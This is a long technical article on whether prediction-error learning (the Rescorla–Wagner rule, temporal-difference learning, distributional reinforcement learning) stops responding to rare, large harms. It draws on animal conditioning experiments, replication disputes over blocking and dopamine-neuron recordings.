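# Does prediction-error learning stop once a rare harm is predicted? The Rescorla–Wagner rule and reward-trained agents

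## The Rescorla–Wagner rule and three meanings of "learning stops"

The Rescorla–Wagner model, published by the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner in 1972, is a mathematical theory of how animals learn that one event predicts another. In the model, an animal learns from an outcome only to the extent that the outcome differs from what it predicted. Once a rat has fully learned that a shock follows a tone, more shocks after the same tone produce no more learning. Many artificial agents, which are programs that choose actions and adjust themselves according to the rewards that follow, learn by a closely related rule. Does such an agent stop learning from a harm once it predicts that harm? The question matters most for harms that are rare and very large, because the agent has few chances to learn and each mistake does great damage.

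### The rule

Rescorla and Wagner wrote their rule for classical conditioning. In an experiment of this kind an animal meets a neutral cue, such as a tone or a light, and then an outcome that matters to it without any training, such as food or a shock (psychologists call the outcome the unconditioned stimulus). After some pairings the animal responds to the cue by itself: it salivates, say, or freezes. The model gives each cue a single number, its associative strength V, for how strongly the cue predicts the outcome. After every trial the number changes by

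ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

Here ΔV is the change in one cue's strength. The constant α reflects how noticeable the cue is, and β reflects how quickly animals learn about that particular outcome; both lie between 0 and 1. The term λ is the most associative strength that the outcome can support, and it is zero on a trial where the outcome does not occur. ΣV is the total strength of all the cues present. Navarro, in *RW1972*, writes this sum as a separate quantity, the expectation. The bracketed term is the prediction error, or what happened minus what the animal expected. Where the distinction between α and β does not matter, theorists usually combine them into one step size, the fraction of the error that each trial corrects, which can be written as α.

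If αβ = 0.2, λ = 1, and a tone starts with V = 0, the error on the first trial is 1, so V rises by 0.2. On the second trial the error is 0.8, so V rises by 0.16, to 0.36. Each trial removes a fifth of the remaining error, so the error after n trials is 0.8ⁿ, which is about 0.11 after 10 trials and 0.01 after 20. After 20 trials, another pairing raises V by about 0.002.

Under the Rescorla–Wagner rule, learning can stop without its effect ending. When the error is zero, ΔV is zero, so V stays at 1. No term in the rule makes a correct prediction fade. V falls only if the tone sounds and the shock doesn't follow. λ is then 0, the first error is −1, and V drops to 0.8, then 0.64, and so on. Psychologists call this decline extinction.

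The textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* derives the same rule from the engineering problem of minimizing the squared difference between outcome and prediction. If a learner adjusts its associative strengths slightly after each trial to reduce that squared difference, the result is the Rescorla–Wagner update. On this view, zero error is the goal, and learning stops there because nothing is left to correct.

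### Blocking

The best-known evidence for an error-driven learning rule predates the Rescorla–Wagner rule. Kamin (1967), in *Predictability, Surprise, Attention, and Conditioning*, described experiments on hungry rats that had learned to press a bar for food. While a rat was pressing, a noise, a light, or both came on for three minutes and ended with a half-second shock. Frightened rats press less, so Kamin measured fear by a suppression ratio, which is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total number during the cue and the three minutes before it. A ratio of 0.50 means the cue had no effect, and a ratio near 0 means the rat almost stopped pressing.

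The groups differed in what they went through before Kamin finally turned on the light alone.

| Pairings of noise with shock | Pairings of noise and light together with shock | Median ratio to the light alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, at 1 milliampere | 0.05 |
| 16, at 1 milliampere | 8, at 1 milliampere | 0.45 |
| 24, at 1 milliampere | None | 0.44 |
| 8, at 4 milliamperes | 8, at 4 milliamperes | 0.36 |
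| 16, at 1 milliampere | 8, at 4 milliamperes | 0.14 |

Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start came to fear the light. Rats that had already learned that the noise predicted the shock hardly feared the light, although it had preceded the shock just as often for them. They feared it no more than rats that first encountered it at the test. Kamin explained this effect, called blocking, by proposing that an outcome produces learning only when it surprises the animal. The Rescorla–Wagner rule expresses this idea mathematically. After the early training, the noise has a strength of about 1 and the light has a strength of 0. Their sum is about 1, so the error is about 0 and the light gains almost no strength.

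When Kamin raised the shock to 4 milliamperes as he added the light to the noise, the rats learned to fear the light. A strong shock throughout had no such effect, so the increase caused the learning (last two rows of the table). In the equation, the increase raised λ and created a new prediction error. A harm that proves worse than predicted therefore restarts learning about every cue present.

Kamin also ruled out the simplest alternative, that the rats never noticed the light. Of 153 rats, 106 were less suppressed when the light first joined the familiar noise than on the trial before, and only 17 were more suppressed. Blocking was not quite complete. In a more sensitive test, Kamin paired the light with shock four more times, and blocked rats learned slightly faster than rats that had never seen the light (median ratios of 0.28 and 0.38). He traced all of this advantage to the first trial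 with both cues. The rats also stayed afraid of the noise, with a median ratio of 0.02 after 16 pairings. In a group that then heard the noise without shocks, the ratio was still 0.02 on the second trial but rose to 0.33 by the eighth.

### Overexpectation

In blocking, the old cue keeps its strength and the new one gains none. The rule also implies that cues can lose strength while the outcome keeps arriving. Suppose an experimenter trains a tone and a light separately, each with the same shock, until both have V = 1, and then presents them together with that one shock. The summed prediction is 2, but the outcome supports only 1, so the error is −1. With a step size of 0.2, each cue falls to 0.8, then to 0.68, and eventually settles at 0.5. Psychologists call this overexpectation, and animals show it. According to *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, animals that go through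 the combined phase respond less to each cue than animals that skip it, despite having received more reinforcement.

The combined prediction ends up correct, but each cue alone now predicts only half the shock that used to follow it. Later training can therefore change a prediction that was already fully learned, even when every later trial contains the harm.

### How well blocking replicates

Animals follow the rule less reliably than this account suggests. *The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) reported fifteen experiments on mice and rats, some with shock and some with food. None produced a statistically significant blocking effect. The last was a preregistered replication of a published experiment, with 60 rats and an estimated chance of more than 90 percent of detecting an effect as large as the original. Together, the fifteen experiments gave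 a Bayes factor of 0.13, which means that the data were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking as if there was. Maes and colleagues also objected to Kamin's comparison group. Those rats had received no shocks before the combined phase, so the blocked rats might have responded less because they were more used to being shocked. Maes and colleagues instead trained their control animals with a different cue before the combined phase.

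Soto (2017), in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*, replied that the failures were unsurprising. Ten of the fifteen experiments used two cues from the same sense, such as a tone and a clicker. In several newer models, similar cues tend to merge into one pattern in the animal's mind. What the animal knows about one cue then either transfers poorly to the pair or transfers so fully to the other cue that the groups don't differ. In three more experiments, the control animals barely responded to the test cue, so there was little response for blocking to reduce. The remaining two failures, both in mice, could be due to chance. Soto added that the theory never rested on blocking alone, and that it predicted overexpectation before experimenters found it.

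Maes, Krypotos and colleagues replied in *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative* that earlier studies had often found blocking with cues from a single sense, and that the models Soto cited predict its complete absence only on an extreme assumption about merging. They put the chance of detecting a real effect at 70 percent or better in each of the ten disputed experiments. If that figure is right, ten independent misses would happen about six times in a million. But the figure depends on effect sizes from published successes, which selective publication may have inflated. Seraganian (2022), in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*, suggested that the failures might be due to how the tests were scored. Kamin scored only the first test trial, whereas the later experiments averaged over several trials without the outcome, during which extinction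 would shrink the difference between the groups.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that blocking exists. Mizunami, Terao and Alvarez (2018), in *Application of a Prediction Error Theory to Pavlovian Conditioning in an Insect*, describe it in crickets, both with water as a reward and with salt as an unpleasant outcome. In people, *Excessive teleological thinking is driven by aberrant associations* found a small effect of 0.15 standard deviations in a task about food allergies, and *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* found none in a virtual maze. Blocking is probably real, but smaller and more sensitive to procedure than the early reports implied.

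There is also some doubt about whether blocking is a failure to learn. In *Blocking as a retrieval failure*, reminder treatments after the blocking procedure led rats to fear the light they had supposedly not learned about, which suggests that they had formed the association but failed to retrieve it. Animals also sometimes learn when the rule's prediction error is zero. If an experimenter first presents a cue many times with no outcome, the animal later takes longer to learn that the cue predicts anything. The model implies no learning during those early trials, because prediction and outcome were both zero, but the later delay shows that some took place.

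Most of this is irrelevant to artificial agents, because a program that contains the Rescorla–Wagner rule follows it by construction. Whether a rat follows the rule is an empirical question. The replication failures count against the rule as a psychological theory, but they would not undermine an inference from the rule to machines.

### From cues to agents

That inference uses some terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn from reward. An agent in some situation takes an action and receives a number, called the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a set of probabilities. The value of a situation or an action is the total future reward the agent expects from it. A harm of size H counts as a reward of −H, so a prediction of harm is negative, whereas in conditioning theory V is positive because it measures how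 strongly a cue predicts a shock. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* calls this treatment of punishment an oversimplification for animals, but it is exact for an artificial agent because whoever designs the training sets the rewards.

The two fields share mathematics as well as vocabulary. The review *Assessment of the Rescorla-Wagner model* notes that researchers came to use equivalence to the model as a benchmark for connectionist models (early neural networks), and often achieved it with the Widrow–Hoff delta rule, an engineering formula of the same form.

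The original rule treats a trial as a single event, with no before and after. Temporal-difference learning extends it to successive moments. Its prediction error is

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

where r is the reward just received, V(now) and V(next) are the values of the present and the following situation, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future. The agent then shifts V(now) by a fraction α of δ. With γ = 0 the future drops out and the Rescorla–Wagner rule remains. Suppose instead that γ = 0.9, and that a corridor always leads to a room where the agent suffers a harm of 100. The room's value settles at −100. The corridor's value settles at −90, although nothing bad ever happens in the corridor itself. Animals make similar inferences: they come to respond to a cue that has only ever preceded another cue, one which they had learned about earlier. The original rule cannot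 account for this.

Neither equation contains an action, so both describe a learner that has no control over what happens to it. A pigeon that sees a lit key before each delivery of food begins to peck the key, but the food arrives whether it pecks or not. Kamin's rats likewise could not affect the shock. Kamin prepared his paper for a symposium on punishment and opened it by warning that his experiments had "no special relevance to the problem of punishment".

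### Three things that can stop

"Learning stops once an agent predicts a harm" can therefore mean different things. One meaning is that the prediction stops changing because it is correct. The harm always follows the tone, V has reached −H, and the error is zero. The agent has lost nothing in this case, since any change in V would make the prediction less accurate.

"Learning stops" can mean that the agent learns nothing about a new cue because another cue already predicts the outcome. This is called blocking. For example, an agent that knows one warning sign may learn nothing about a second sign that has always accompanied it, leaving it unprepared when the second appears alone.

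"Learning stops" can also mean that training no longer discourages a harmful action. Let q be the probability that the agent takes some risky action. If q stops falling while still well above zero, the agent keeps doing harm. Of the three meanings, this one matters most for safety, and the Rescorla–Wagner rule has no symbol for q.

An argument from the rule to artificial agents has to show that the agent's actions settle once its predictions do. A forceful version starts from the fact that, in many designs, a single prediction error corrects both the agent's predictions and its policy. Early in training the harm is unexpected, the error is large and negative, and q falls. The prediction falls too, and once it reaches −H, the error is zero and the harm no longer changes the policy. If q is 0.3 at that moment, it stays at 0.3, and the agent causes the harm on three occasions out of ten while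 predicting it correctly each time. A faster predictor would make things worse, since the discouragement would end sooner. Blocking would also keep the agent from learning new signs of the danger.

The argument's conclusion follows if its premises hold. One premise is that the agent subtracts from the outcome a prediction that already assumes the risky action, so a harm caused by that action leaves no error. Another is that the agent uses its predictions for nothing else. An agent that compared the predicted values of its options before acting would avoid an action with a predicted value of −H for as long as that prediction lasted. The argument's idea of a "predicted" harm also comes from experiments in which the shock followed every tone. When a harm follows an action once in a thousand times, a correct prediction is an average that no single outcome equals.

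## The size of the prediction error when a harm is rare

Suppose an agent keeps taking the same risky action. With probability p, the action causes a harm of size H, and the reward r is −H. Otherwise r is 0. The action has no later effects, so it is enough to use the basic rule, which changes V by α(r − V) after each trial.

### The average error and the single error

The average reward is −pH, so V changes on average by α(−pH − V). This change is negative when V is above −pH, positive when V is below it, and zero when V equals it. V therefore drifts toward −pH from any starting point.

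At the resting point, the error on a trial with the harm is −H − (−pH), which equals −H(1 − p). The error on a trial without the harm is 0 − (−pH), which equals +pH. Harmful trials are a fraction p of the total, so they contribute −p(1 − p)H to the average error. Harmless trials contribute +p(1 − p)H, so the average error is zero.

The average error is therefore zero, but no single error is zero unless the harm is certain or impossible. The table shows the values for H = 100, and the last column uses a step size of 0.1.

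| Probability of harm | Resting point of V | Error when the harm occurs | Error when it does not | Long-run standard deviation of V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 0 | (never happens) | 0 |
| 0.5 | −50 | −50 | +50 | 11.5 |
| 0.1 | −10 | −90 | +10 | 6.9 |
| 0.001 | −0.1 | −99.9 | +0.1 | 0.73 |

Kamin's rats received a shock after every noise, so they belong in the first row. If an agent correctly predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance of harm, its prediction error each time the harm happens is still 99.9% of the harm's size.

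Because single errors persist, V never settles completely. Let D be the distance between V and its resting point, and let e be the difference between a trial's reward and the average reward. After each trial the new distance is (1 − α)D + αe. The variance of e is p(1 − p)H², and e is independent of D, so the variances add. In the long run the variance of D no longer changes from one trial to the next, which gives

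Var(V) = (1 − α)² Var(V) + α² p(1 − p)H²

and therefore

Var(V) = α/(2 − α) · p(1 − p)H²

Yuille (2005) proved this result for an outcome that is either 1 or 0 in *The Rescorla-Wagner Algorithm and Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Causal Parameters*. Multiplying by H² converts it to a harm of size H. *Sharp Stationary Gaussian Approximation for Constant-Stepsize SGD* (2026) derives the same factor, α/(2 − α), for an example of stochastic gradient descent, which trains neural networks by making small, repeated corrections.

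### One harm in a thousand trials

If H = 100, p = 1/1000 and α = 0.1, the average prediction is −0.1, but V is rarely near that value.

After a long run without harm, V is almost 0. A harm then produces an error of about −100, and V drops to about −10. Each harmless trial moves V a tenth of the way back to 0, so V is about −1 after 22 harmless trials and −0.097 after 44, when 99% of the change is gone. About 96% of the time, the next harm comes after at least 44 harmless trials, so V is almost 0 again and the error is again about −100.

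The average prediction is −0.1 because the predictions after one harm (−10, −9, −8.1 and so on) sum to −100, and there is one harm per thousand trials. V is below −0.1 on only about 4% of trials and understates the danger on the other 96%. Its standard deviation is about seven times the size of its average.

Learning does not stop in this example, since the hundredth harm changes V about as much as the first did. The problem is that the change fades through ordinary extinction, even though the danger stays the same.

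A smaller step size makes the prediction steadier. With α = 0.0001, the standard deviation of V falls to about 0.02. But an agent that starts from V = 0 needs about 7,000 trials to get halfway to −0.1 and about 23,000 to get 90% of the way, and by then it has caused about 23 harms. Even then, the next harm produces an error of −99.9. No constant step size can remove that error, because it comes from the harm's rarity.

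### Different step sizes for harmful and harmless trials

The original Rescorla–Wagner rule allows a shock and the absence of a shock to have different values of β. *PALMS* (2026), a program that simulates models of conditioning, lets the user enter both values, because the model needs them to account for some experiments. Let α₁ be the step size on harmful trials and α₀ the step size on harmless ones. The average change in V is zero when

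V = −H · pα₁ / (pα₁ + (1 − p)α₀)

The same result follows from Yuille's general theorem for a rule with a single weight. When the step sizes are equal, V is −pH. When the harm is rare and the step sizes are not too far apart, V is roughly −pH times α₁/α₀.

In the main example, suppose α₁ stays at 0.1 and α₀ falls to 0.01. V then settles at about −0.99, ten times the true average loss. The effect of a harm also lasts longer, since it now takes 459 harmless trials to undo 99% of it. If the two values are swapped, V settles at about −0.01 and the agent underestimates the danger tenfold.

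Researchers use such models for people too. *Applying Bayesian Multilevel Modeling to Single Trial Dynamics* fits separate learning rates to trials with and without an unpleasant outcome. *Habenula–ventral tegmental area functional coupling and risk aversion in humans* uses separate rates for positive and negative prediction errors, and notes that unequal rates push the learned expectation away from the true mean. The two schemes are equivalent for a single harm of fixed size, because the harm always causes a negative error and its absence a positive one.

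Unequal step sizes can make an agent more cautious, but they barely reduce the error. With V at −0.99, a harm still produces an error of −99. To halve the error, α₀ would have to be about a thousandth of α₁, and V would then settle at −50, 500 times the average loss.

### Step sizes that shrink with experience

Because the step size multiplies the error, learning can slow almost to nothing while the error is as large as it can be.

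Yuille points out that the fluctuations in V disappear if the step size decreases over time. The simplest choice is a step size of 1/n on trial n, which makes V the average of all the rewards so far. Gershman (2015), in *A Unifying Probabilistic View of Associative Learning*, shows that with a suitably decreasing step size the Rescorla–Wagner rule converges on the maximum likelihood estimate, the associative strengths that make the observed rewards most probable. The step sizes must add up to infinity, so that V can move any distance, while their squares must add up to a finite number, so that the fluctuations die out. A step size of 1/n meets both conditions, but a constant step size fails the second.

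Now suppose the first harm comes on trial 10,000. The agent predicted 0, so the error is −100, but V moves only to −0.01. With a constant step size of 0.1, V would have moved to −10.

Whether −0.01 is too small a response depends on whether the action's risk has changed. If it hasn't, one harm in 10,000 trials averages −0.01, and −10 is far too large an estimate of the harm. But if the action has just become dangerous and now causes the harm one time in ten, its value is −10. An agent with a step size of 1/n then needs another 10,000 trials, and about 1,000 harms, before V reaches even −5. With a constant step size of 0.1, it needs about seven trials on average.

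A Bayesian learner, which starts from a range of possible probabilities and reweights them after every outcome, never treats the harm as impossible, but it responds to the first one just as weakly. *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling* (2026) proves that in one kind of bandit task (a repeated choice between options with uncertain payoffs) such a learner makes the same decisions as a Rescorla–Wagner agent with a suitable adaptive learning rate. If the Bayesian learner starts with every value of p equally likely, its estimate of p is 1/10,001 after 9,999 harmless trials and 2/10,002 after the first harm. If it is given the size of the harm in advance, its prediction goes from about −0.01 to −0.02.

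### Learning rates that depend on surprise

Both constant and steadily shrinking step sizes ignore how surprising recent events were. Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A Model for Pavlovian Learning*, proposed that surprise controls how readily an animal learns about a cue. They called this readiness the cue's associability, and set it equal to the absolute size of the prediction error on the previous trial:

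associability on trial n = |λ − ΣV| on trial n − 1

The cue's strength then increases by the product of the cue's associability, its salience and the intensity of the outcome. Unlike in the Rescorla–Wagner model, a fully predicted shock can still produce learning, but not about a cue that has predicted its consequences correctly.

The model also implies that a surprise affects learning one trial late. Pearce and Hall cite an experiment by Mackintosh, Bygrave and Picton in which rats learned that a light predicted a shock, then received the light and a tone together. For some rats, an unexpected second shock followed ten seconds after the first. The second shock did not increase learning about the tone on that trial, but on the next trial the rats that had received it learned more about the tone than the others.

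This delay is a serious weakness when a harm has a probability of 1/1000. After a long harmless stretch, the agent correctly predicts that nothing will happen and associability is close to zero, so the agent learns almost nothing when the harm occurs. The surprise raises associability for the next trial, but that trial is harmless 999 times out of 1,000. Such an agent would learn mainly from harms that happened to occur close together.

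A surprising harm can speed up the loss of fear. Pearce and Hall trained two groups of rats to expect a weak shock after a tone, and gave one group an unexpectedly strong shock on the last training trial. Both groups then heard the tone without a shock. The surprised rats were slightly more afraid at first, but lost their fear faster and were significantly less afraid on the later trials. In another of their experiments, rats that had learned to expect a moderate shock were slow to learn that the same tone now signaled a stronger one. Presenting the tone twice without a shock removed this handicap.

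The one-trial delay is a simplification, and Pearce and Hall suggested that associability probably reflects an average over several earlier trials. The later hybrid model in *Dissociable Learning Processes Underlie Human Pain Conditioning* combines their idea with the Rescorla–Wagner rule. The current error changes the prediction, with associability as the step size, and associability then moves part of the way toward the absolute value of that error. In this model, the first harm after a long period without harm still changes the prediction only slightly, because associability has decayed.

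There is good evidence that surprise raises learning rates in people. In *Signed and unsigned reward prediction errors dynamically enhance learning and memory*, volunteers repeatedly estimated how much money a category of pictures was worth. Their learning rates rose with the absolute size of the error in both experiments, and the best-fitting models included both a Pearce–Hall component and a gradual decay in the learning rate. But the outcomes were sums of money, and in one experiment each person saw only 15 trials per category, so the results provide little evidence about events that happen once in a thousand trials.

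### Learning rates that depend on uncertainty

Gershman describes another account, in which the learning rate reflects how uncertain the learner is. It uses the Kalman filter, an engineering method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The learner keeps its estimate V together with a variance Σ that measures its uncertainty about V. It assumes that the true value drifts at random by an amount with variance τ² per trial, and that rewards scatter around the true value with variance σ². With a single cue, the step size, which engineers call the gain, is

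k = (Σ + τ²) / (Σ + τ² + σ²)

Each observation reduces the uncertainty by the fraction k, so the gain falls as observations accumulate. If the learner assumes no drift, the gain shrinks roughly as 1/n. If it assumes some drift, the gain levels off when each trial's drift adds as much uncertainty as each observation removes.

The formula for Σ contains no prediction error, so a harm of 100 after 10,000 quiet trials changes the gain exactly as another harmless trial would. The Kalman filter differs sharply from the Pearce–Hall model in this respect, although in both a long harmless history weakens the response to a first harm. Time away from the cue does raise the gain, because uncertainty keeps growing while the learner has nothing to observe.

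The filter also helps judge whether a step size is reasonable. In the main example, σ² is 9.99, so a steady gain of 0.1 is right for a learner that expects the action's true value to drift by about 0.33 per trial (one standard deviation), more than three times the value itself. If the learner expected a drift of only 0.001 per trial, the right gain would be about 0.0003. Using a constant step size of 0.1 therefore amounts to assuming that the action's value changes greatly from trial to trial.

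The filter is also limited with rare harms because it assumes that rewards follow a bell curve. Under that assumption, a reward of −100 is more than 31 standard deviations from the mean and should practically never happen. A person who saw such an outcome would suspect that the assumptions were wrong, but the basic filter keeps its assumed variances fixed and applies the same gain as before.

### What a single average hides

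An action that always gives a reward of −0.1 and an action that gives −100 once in a thousand times, and 0 otherwise, have the same equilibrium value, V = −0.1. The first action's prediction error fades to zero, while the second action keeps producing errors of −99.9 when the harm occurs. But the rule does not store past errors, so an agent that chooses by comparing values will be indifferent between the two actions once it has learned both values accurately.

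That indifference is correct if one loss of 100 is as bad as a thousand losses of 0.1, but a mistake if the designer cares about the worst case in a way the reward does not reflect.

Distributional reinforcement learning addresses this loss of information by learning the range of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The agent C51 uses a fixed list of possible total rewards and learns a probability for each. It can represent a 0.1% chance of losing 100 if its list extends to −100. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced QR-DQN, which instead uses a fixed list of probabilities and learns the total reward that corresponds to each.

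Each of QR-DQN's estimates is a quantile, the level that outcomes fall below with a given probability τ. In the simplest version, an estimate moves down by α(1 − τ) after an outcome below it and up by ατ after any other outcome. These movements balance when a fraction τ of outcomes fall below the estimate.

In their main tests, Dabney and colleagues used 200 quantiles, the largest number they tried. The method places each estimate at the midpoint of an equal slice of probability, so the lowest is at 0.25% and the next at 0.75%. A harm with a probability of 0.1% falls below all of them. Since the other 99.9% of outcomes are 0, all 200 estimates settle at 0, and so does their average. A method that learned only a single average would have settled at −0.1.

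To register the harm, the agent would need more than 500 quantiles. With 1,000, the lowest estimate would settle at −100 and the others at 0, which gives the correct average of −0.1. The lowest estimate could take very long to reach −100, because the size of each update does not depend on the size of the harm. With α = 0.1, it falls by about 0.1 at each harm and regains half of that over the harmless trials between harms, so it needs about 2,000 harms to get there.

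The more successful version of QR-DQN has a related problem. Its corrections are proportional to the error up to a size of 1, and any larger error counts as 1. Dabney and colleagues note that DQN, an earlier game-playing agent, does the same. If a DQN-style agent that learns a single average received the unscaled rewards of the main example, its upward and downward corrections would balance at V = −0.001, a hundredth of the true average loss. The value would be the same if the harm were a million. With 200 quantiles and the same cap, the average is about −0.006.

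A later agent, IQN, draws its probabilities at random instead of fixing them in advance. According to *Fully Parameterized Quantile Function for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2019), IQN can use only a limited number of them in practice, such as 32, to estimate an action's value. Even if IQN had learned the distribution perfectly, about 97% of these estimates would include no probability below 0.1%, so they would miss the harm. In the other 3%, the harm would appear as an average loss of about 3 or more.

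Representing the distribution of returns in finer detail would not by itself make these agents more careful. QR-DQN reached a median score of 211% of a human baseline on 57 Atari games, compared with 178% for C51 and 79% for DQN, but it still chose the action with the highest average return. Even with enough quantiles to represent the harm, it would be indifferent between a certain loss of 0.1 and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 100, unless its designers gave it an objective that puts extra weight on the worst outcomes.

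## What dopamine recordings show about predicted rewards and harms

In the 1990s neuroscientists described brain cells whose firing closely resembled the prediction errors calculated so far. These cells release dopamine, a chemical that affects how other neurons respond and how the connections between them change. Most of them lie in two small regions of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra, and their fibers reach areas involved in motivation and choice. Recordings from them are the best-known biological evidence that a predicted outcome produces no learning, but nearly all of that evidence concerns rewards, often drops of fruit juice.

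### Firing to unpredicted reward

Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, reviewed recordings from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. In one task, a small light came on, the monkey touched a lever, and juice followed. Early in training, most of the neurons fired a short burst after the juice. After several days of training, they no longer responded to the juice and fired the burst when the light came on. If the monkey made a mistake and got no juice, firing dropped well below its usual rate at the moment the juice should have arrived. Such responses occurred in 55 to 80% of the dopamine neurons.

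Schultz and colleagues compared this pattern with the temporal-difference error, δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). When juice arrives unpredicted, r is positive and V(now) is zero, so δ is positive. When predicted juice arrives, V(now) cancels r and δ is zero. When predicted juice fails to arrive, r is zero but V(now) is still positive, so δ is negative. The burst at the light also fits, because nothing before the light predicted juice, so the expected value rises when it comes on.

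Prediction therefore removes the error at the outcome, but an error still occurs earlier in the trial. By the same arithmetic (ignoring discounting), a fully predicted harm of 100 produces no error when it happens, but an unexpected warning of it produces an error of about −100. If an earlier event reliably precedes the warning, the error moves back to that event.

Schultz and colleagues also proposed that the brain uses the same signal to choose actions, repeating those that come with a rise in dopamine and avoiding those that come with a fall. The argument that agents stop learning depends on predictions and actions sharing this error signal. But Schultz and colleagues counted predictions as correct once the *average* error was zero, and they treated the remaining fluctuations as an evaluation of each action.

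### Blocking in single neurons

A neuron might stop responding to familiar juice simply because it has habituated. Blocking, which Kamin found in rats, is a stricter test of prediction because it compares two cues that have preceded the same reward equally often. *Dopamine responses comply with basic assumptions of formal learning theory* (Waelti, Dickinson and Schultz, 2001) tested blocking in monkeys with four pictures. Juice followed picture A, and nothing followed picture B. The experimenters then showed A with a new picture X, and B with a new picture Y, and gave juice after both pairs. Because A already predicted juice, the juice was a surprise only after B and Y.

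When X and Y later appeared alone, the monkeys licked in anticipation for a median of 323 milliseconds after Y and 0 after X. They had looked at all four pictures, so they had not missed X. Of 85 dopamine neurons, 39 responded to Y but not to X, and none responded only to X. Another 16 responded to both and 30 to neither. Waelti and colleagues thought most of the 16 responded to X because it resembled rewarded pictures, since 13 of them had also responded to B before any juice followed it.

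The responses to the juice itself differed less sharply. Early in the paired phase, 19 of 38 neurons responded to the surprising juice and 9 of 38 to the predicted juice. So half of the neurons did not respond detectably to a reward that the theory counts as a large positive error, and about a quarter responded to one that should have produced almost no error. The difference was clearer when juice was omitted. Firing fell in 30 of 85 neurons after Y and in only one after X. The monkeys did not expect juice after X, so its absence was not worse than expected.

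### Switching the neurons on and off

Recordings alone cannot establish that dopamine causes learning, as *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* points out. In *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013) therefore created the missing error artificially using optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons sensitive to light so that an implanted optical fiber can control them.

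Rats first learned that they could get sucrose from a port during a sound. The experimenters then added a visual cue to the sound and kept the sucrose the same, which should block learning about the visual cue. In one group, they used light to make dopamine neurons fire for one second as each predicted sucrose delivery began. A second group received the same stimulation between trials, and a third received the light pulses but lacked the gene that makes the neurons respond to them. On the first test with the visual cue alone, the first group spent more time in the port than either of the others. The stimulation did not make rats prefer one of two equally attractive sucrose solutions, so it probably hadn't worked by making the sucrose taste better.

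Steinberg and colleagues' result is less clear-cut than it is often taken to be, because it depends on how many test trials are scored. The difference between groups was clear on the first trial but fell just short of significance when averaged over all three (p = 0.055). In their preliminary experiment without stimulation, blocking was significant over three trials (p = 0.003) but not on the first (p = 0.095). The choice between scoring one trial and scoring several also matters a great deal in the dispute over whether blocking replicates.

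In a second experiment, Steinberg and colleagues replaced the sucrose with water. Rats whose dopamine neurons were stimulated as the water arrived kept responding to the cue, while rats without this well-timed stimulation soon lost interest in it. The next day, with no stimulation, the first group still went to the port faster than the other rats but spent no more time there.

Switching off dopamine neurons, the opposite manipulation, is closer to the case of harm. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment of this kind, a variant of overexpectation that Chang and colleagues published in 2016. Rats learned that each of two cues predicted one food pellet. The experimenters then presented both cues together and gave two pellets, exactly what the cues jointly predicted, so neither cue should have lost strength. But they briefly switched off dopamine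 neurons as the pellets arrived. Afterward the rats responded less to each cue alone, as they would have if they had received less food than predicted. Briefly silencing these neurons can therefore lower a prediction even when the outcome matches it.

These experiments also bear on whether blocking is a failure to learn. A rat might instead learn about the blocked cue but suppress its response because the other cue has a stronger association. A weak dopamine response to the blocked cue could then reflect that comparison. Nasser and colleagues argue that the stimulation experiment favors the learning account, because stimulating rats during training changed how they responded later, after the stimulation had stopped.

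### Rare rewards

The standard rule gives an error of a given size the same effect whether such errors are common or rare, but dopamine neurons appear to respond differently in the two cases. *Rare Rewards Amplify Dopamine Responses* (Rothenhoefer, Hong and colleagues, 2021) reports recordings from two macaques that had learned to associate two pictures with juice over thousands of trials. Each picture preceded one of three amounts of juice. The average was 0.4 milliliters for both pictures, but the smallest and largest amounts were rare after the "Normal" picture.

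| Juice (ml) | Prediction error (ml) | Probability after the Uniform picture | Probability after the Normal picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 1/3 | 2/15 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 | 11/15 |
| 0.6 | +0.2 | 1/3 | 2/15 |

The comparison works only if the monkeys valued the two pictures equally. When choosing directly between them, one monkey picked the Normal option 53% of the time, which did not differ reliably from chance. Both monkeys also accepted about the same fixed amount of juice in exchange for either option, and their dopamine neurons responded similarly to the two pictures. The same amount of juice therefore produced the same conventional prediction error after either picture.

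The neural responses to the juice nevertheless differed. When they were rare, the largest amount produced a stronger burst and the smallest a deeper drop. Of the 40 neurons with enough trials to analyze, 29 had a steeper response to reward size after the Normal picture. The effect held both when Rothenhoefer and colleagues presented the two pictures equally often and when they matched the number of nonzero errors. Novelty can't explain the difference, because the monkeys received each amount hundreds of times per session.

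Rothenhoefer and colleagues also tested the idea from distributional reinforcement learning that different neurons hold different predictions and together represent the range of outcomes. For each neuron, they estimated the reward size at which its response switched from a drop to a burst. These points were more spread out for the Uniform picture, as the theory implies. But correcting for this spread did not remove the stronger responses to rare rewards, so single neurons also seem to adapt to the distribution.

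The cause may be the spread of the rewards. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010), a review of such recordings, describes an experiment in which each picture predicted two equally likely amounts of juice. The larger amount produced the same burst for every picture, although the amounts differed as much as tenfold. The neurons behaved as if they divided the error by the standard deviation of the predicted rewards. In the rare-reward experiment, the standard deviation is about 0.163 for the Uniform picture and 0.103 for the Normal one, so an error of 0.2 is about 1.2 standard deviations for the Uniform picture and 1.9 for the Normal one. Rothenhoefer and colleagues say that more experiments are needed to separate the effects of the standard deviation on learning from those of other features of the distribution, such as the weight of its tails.

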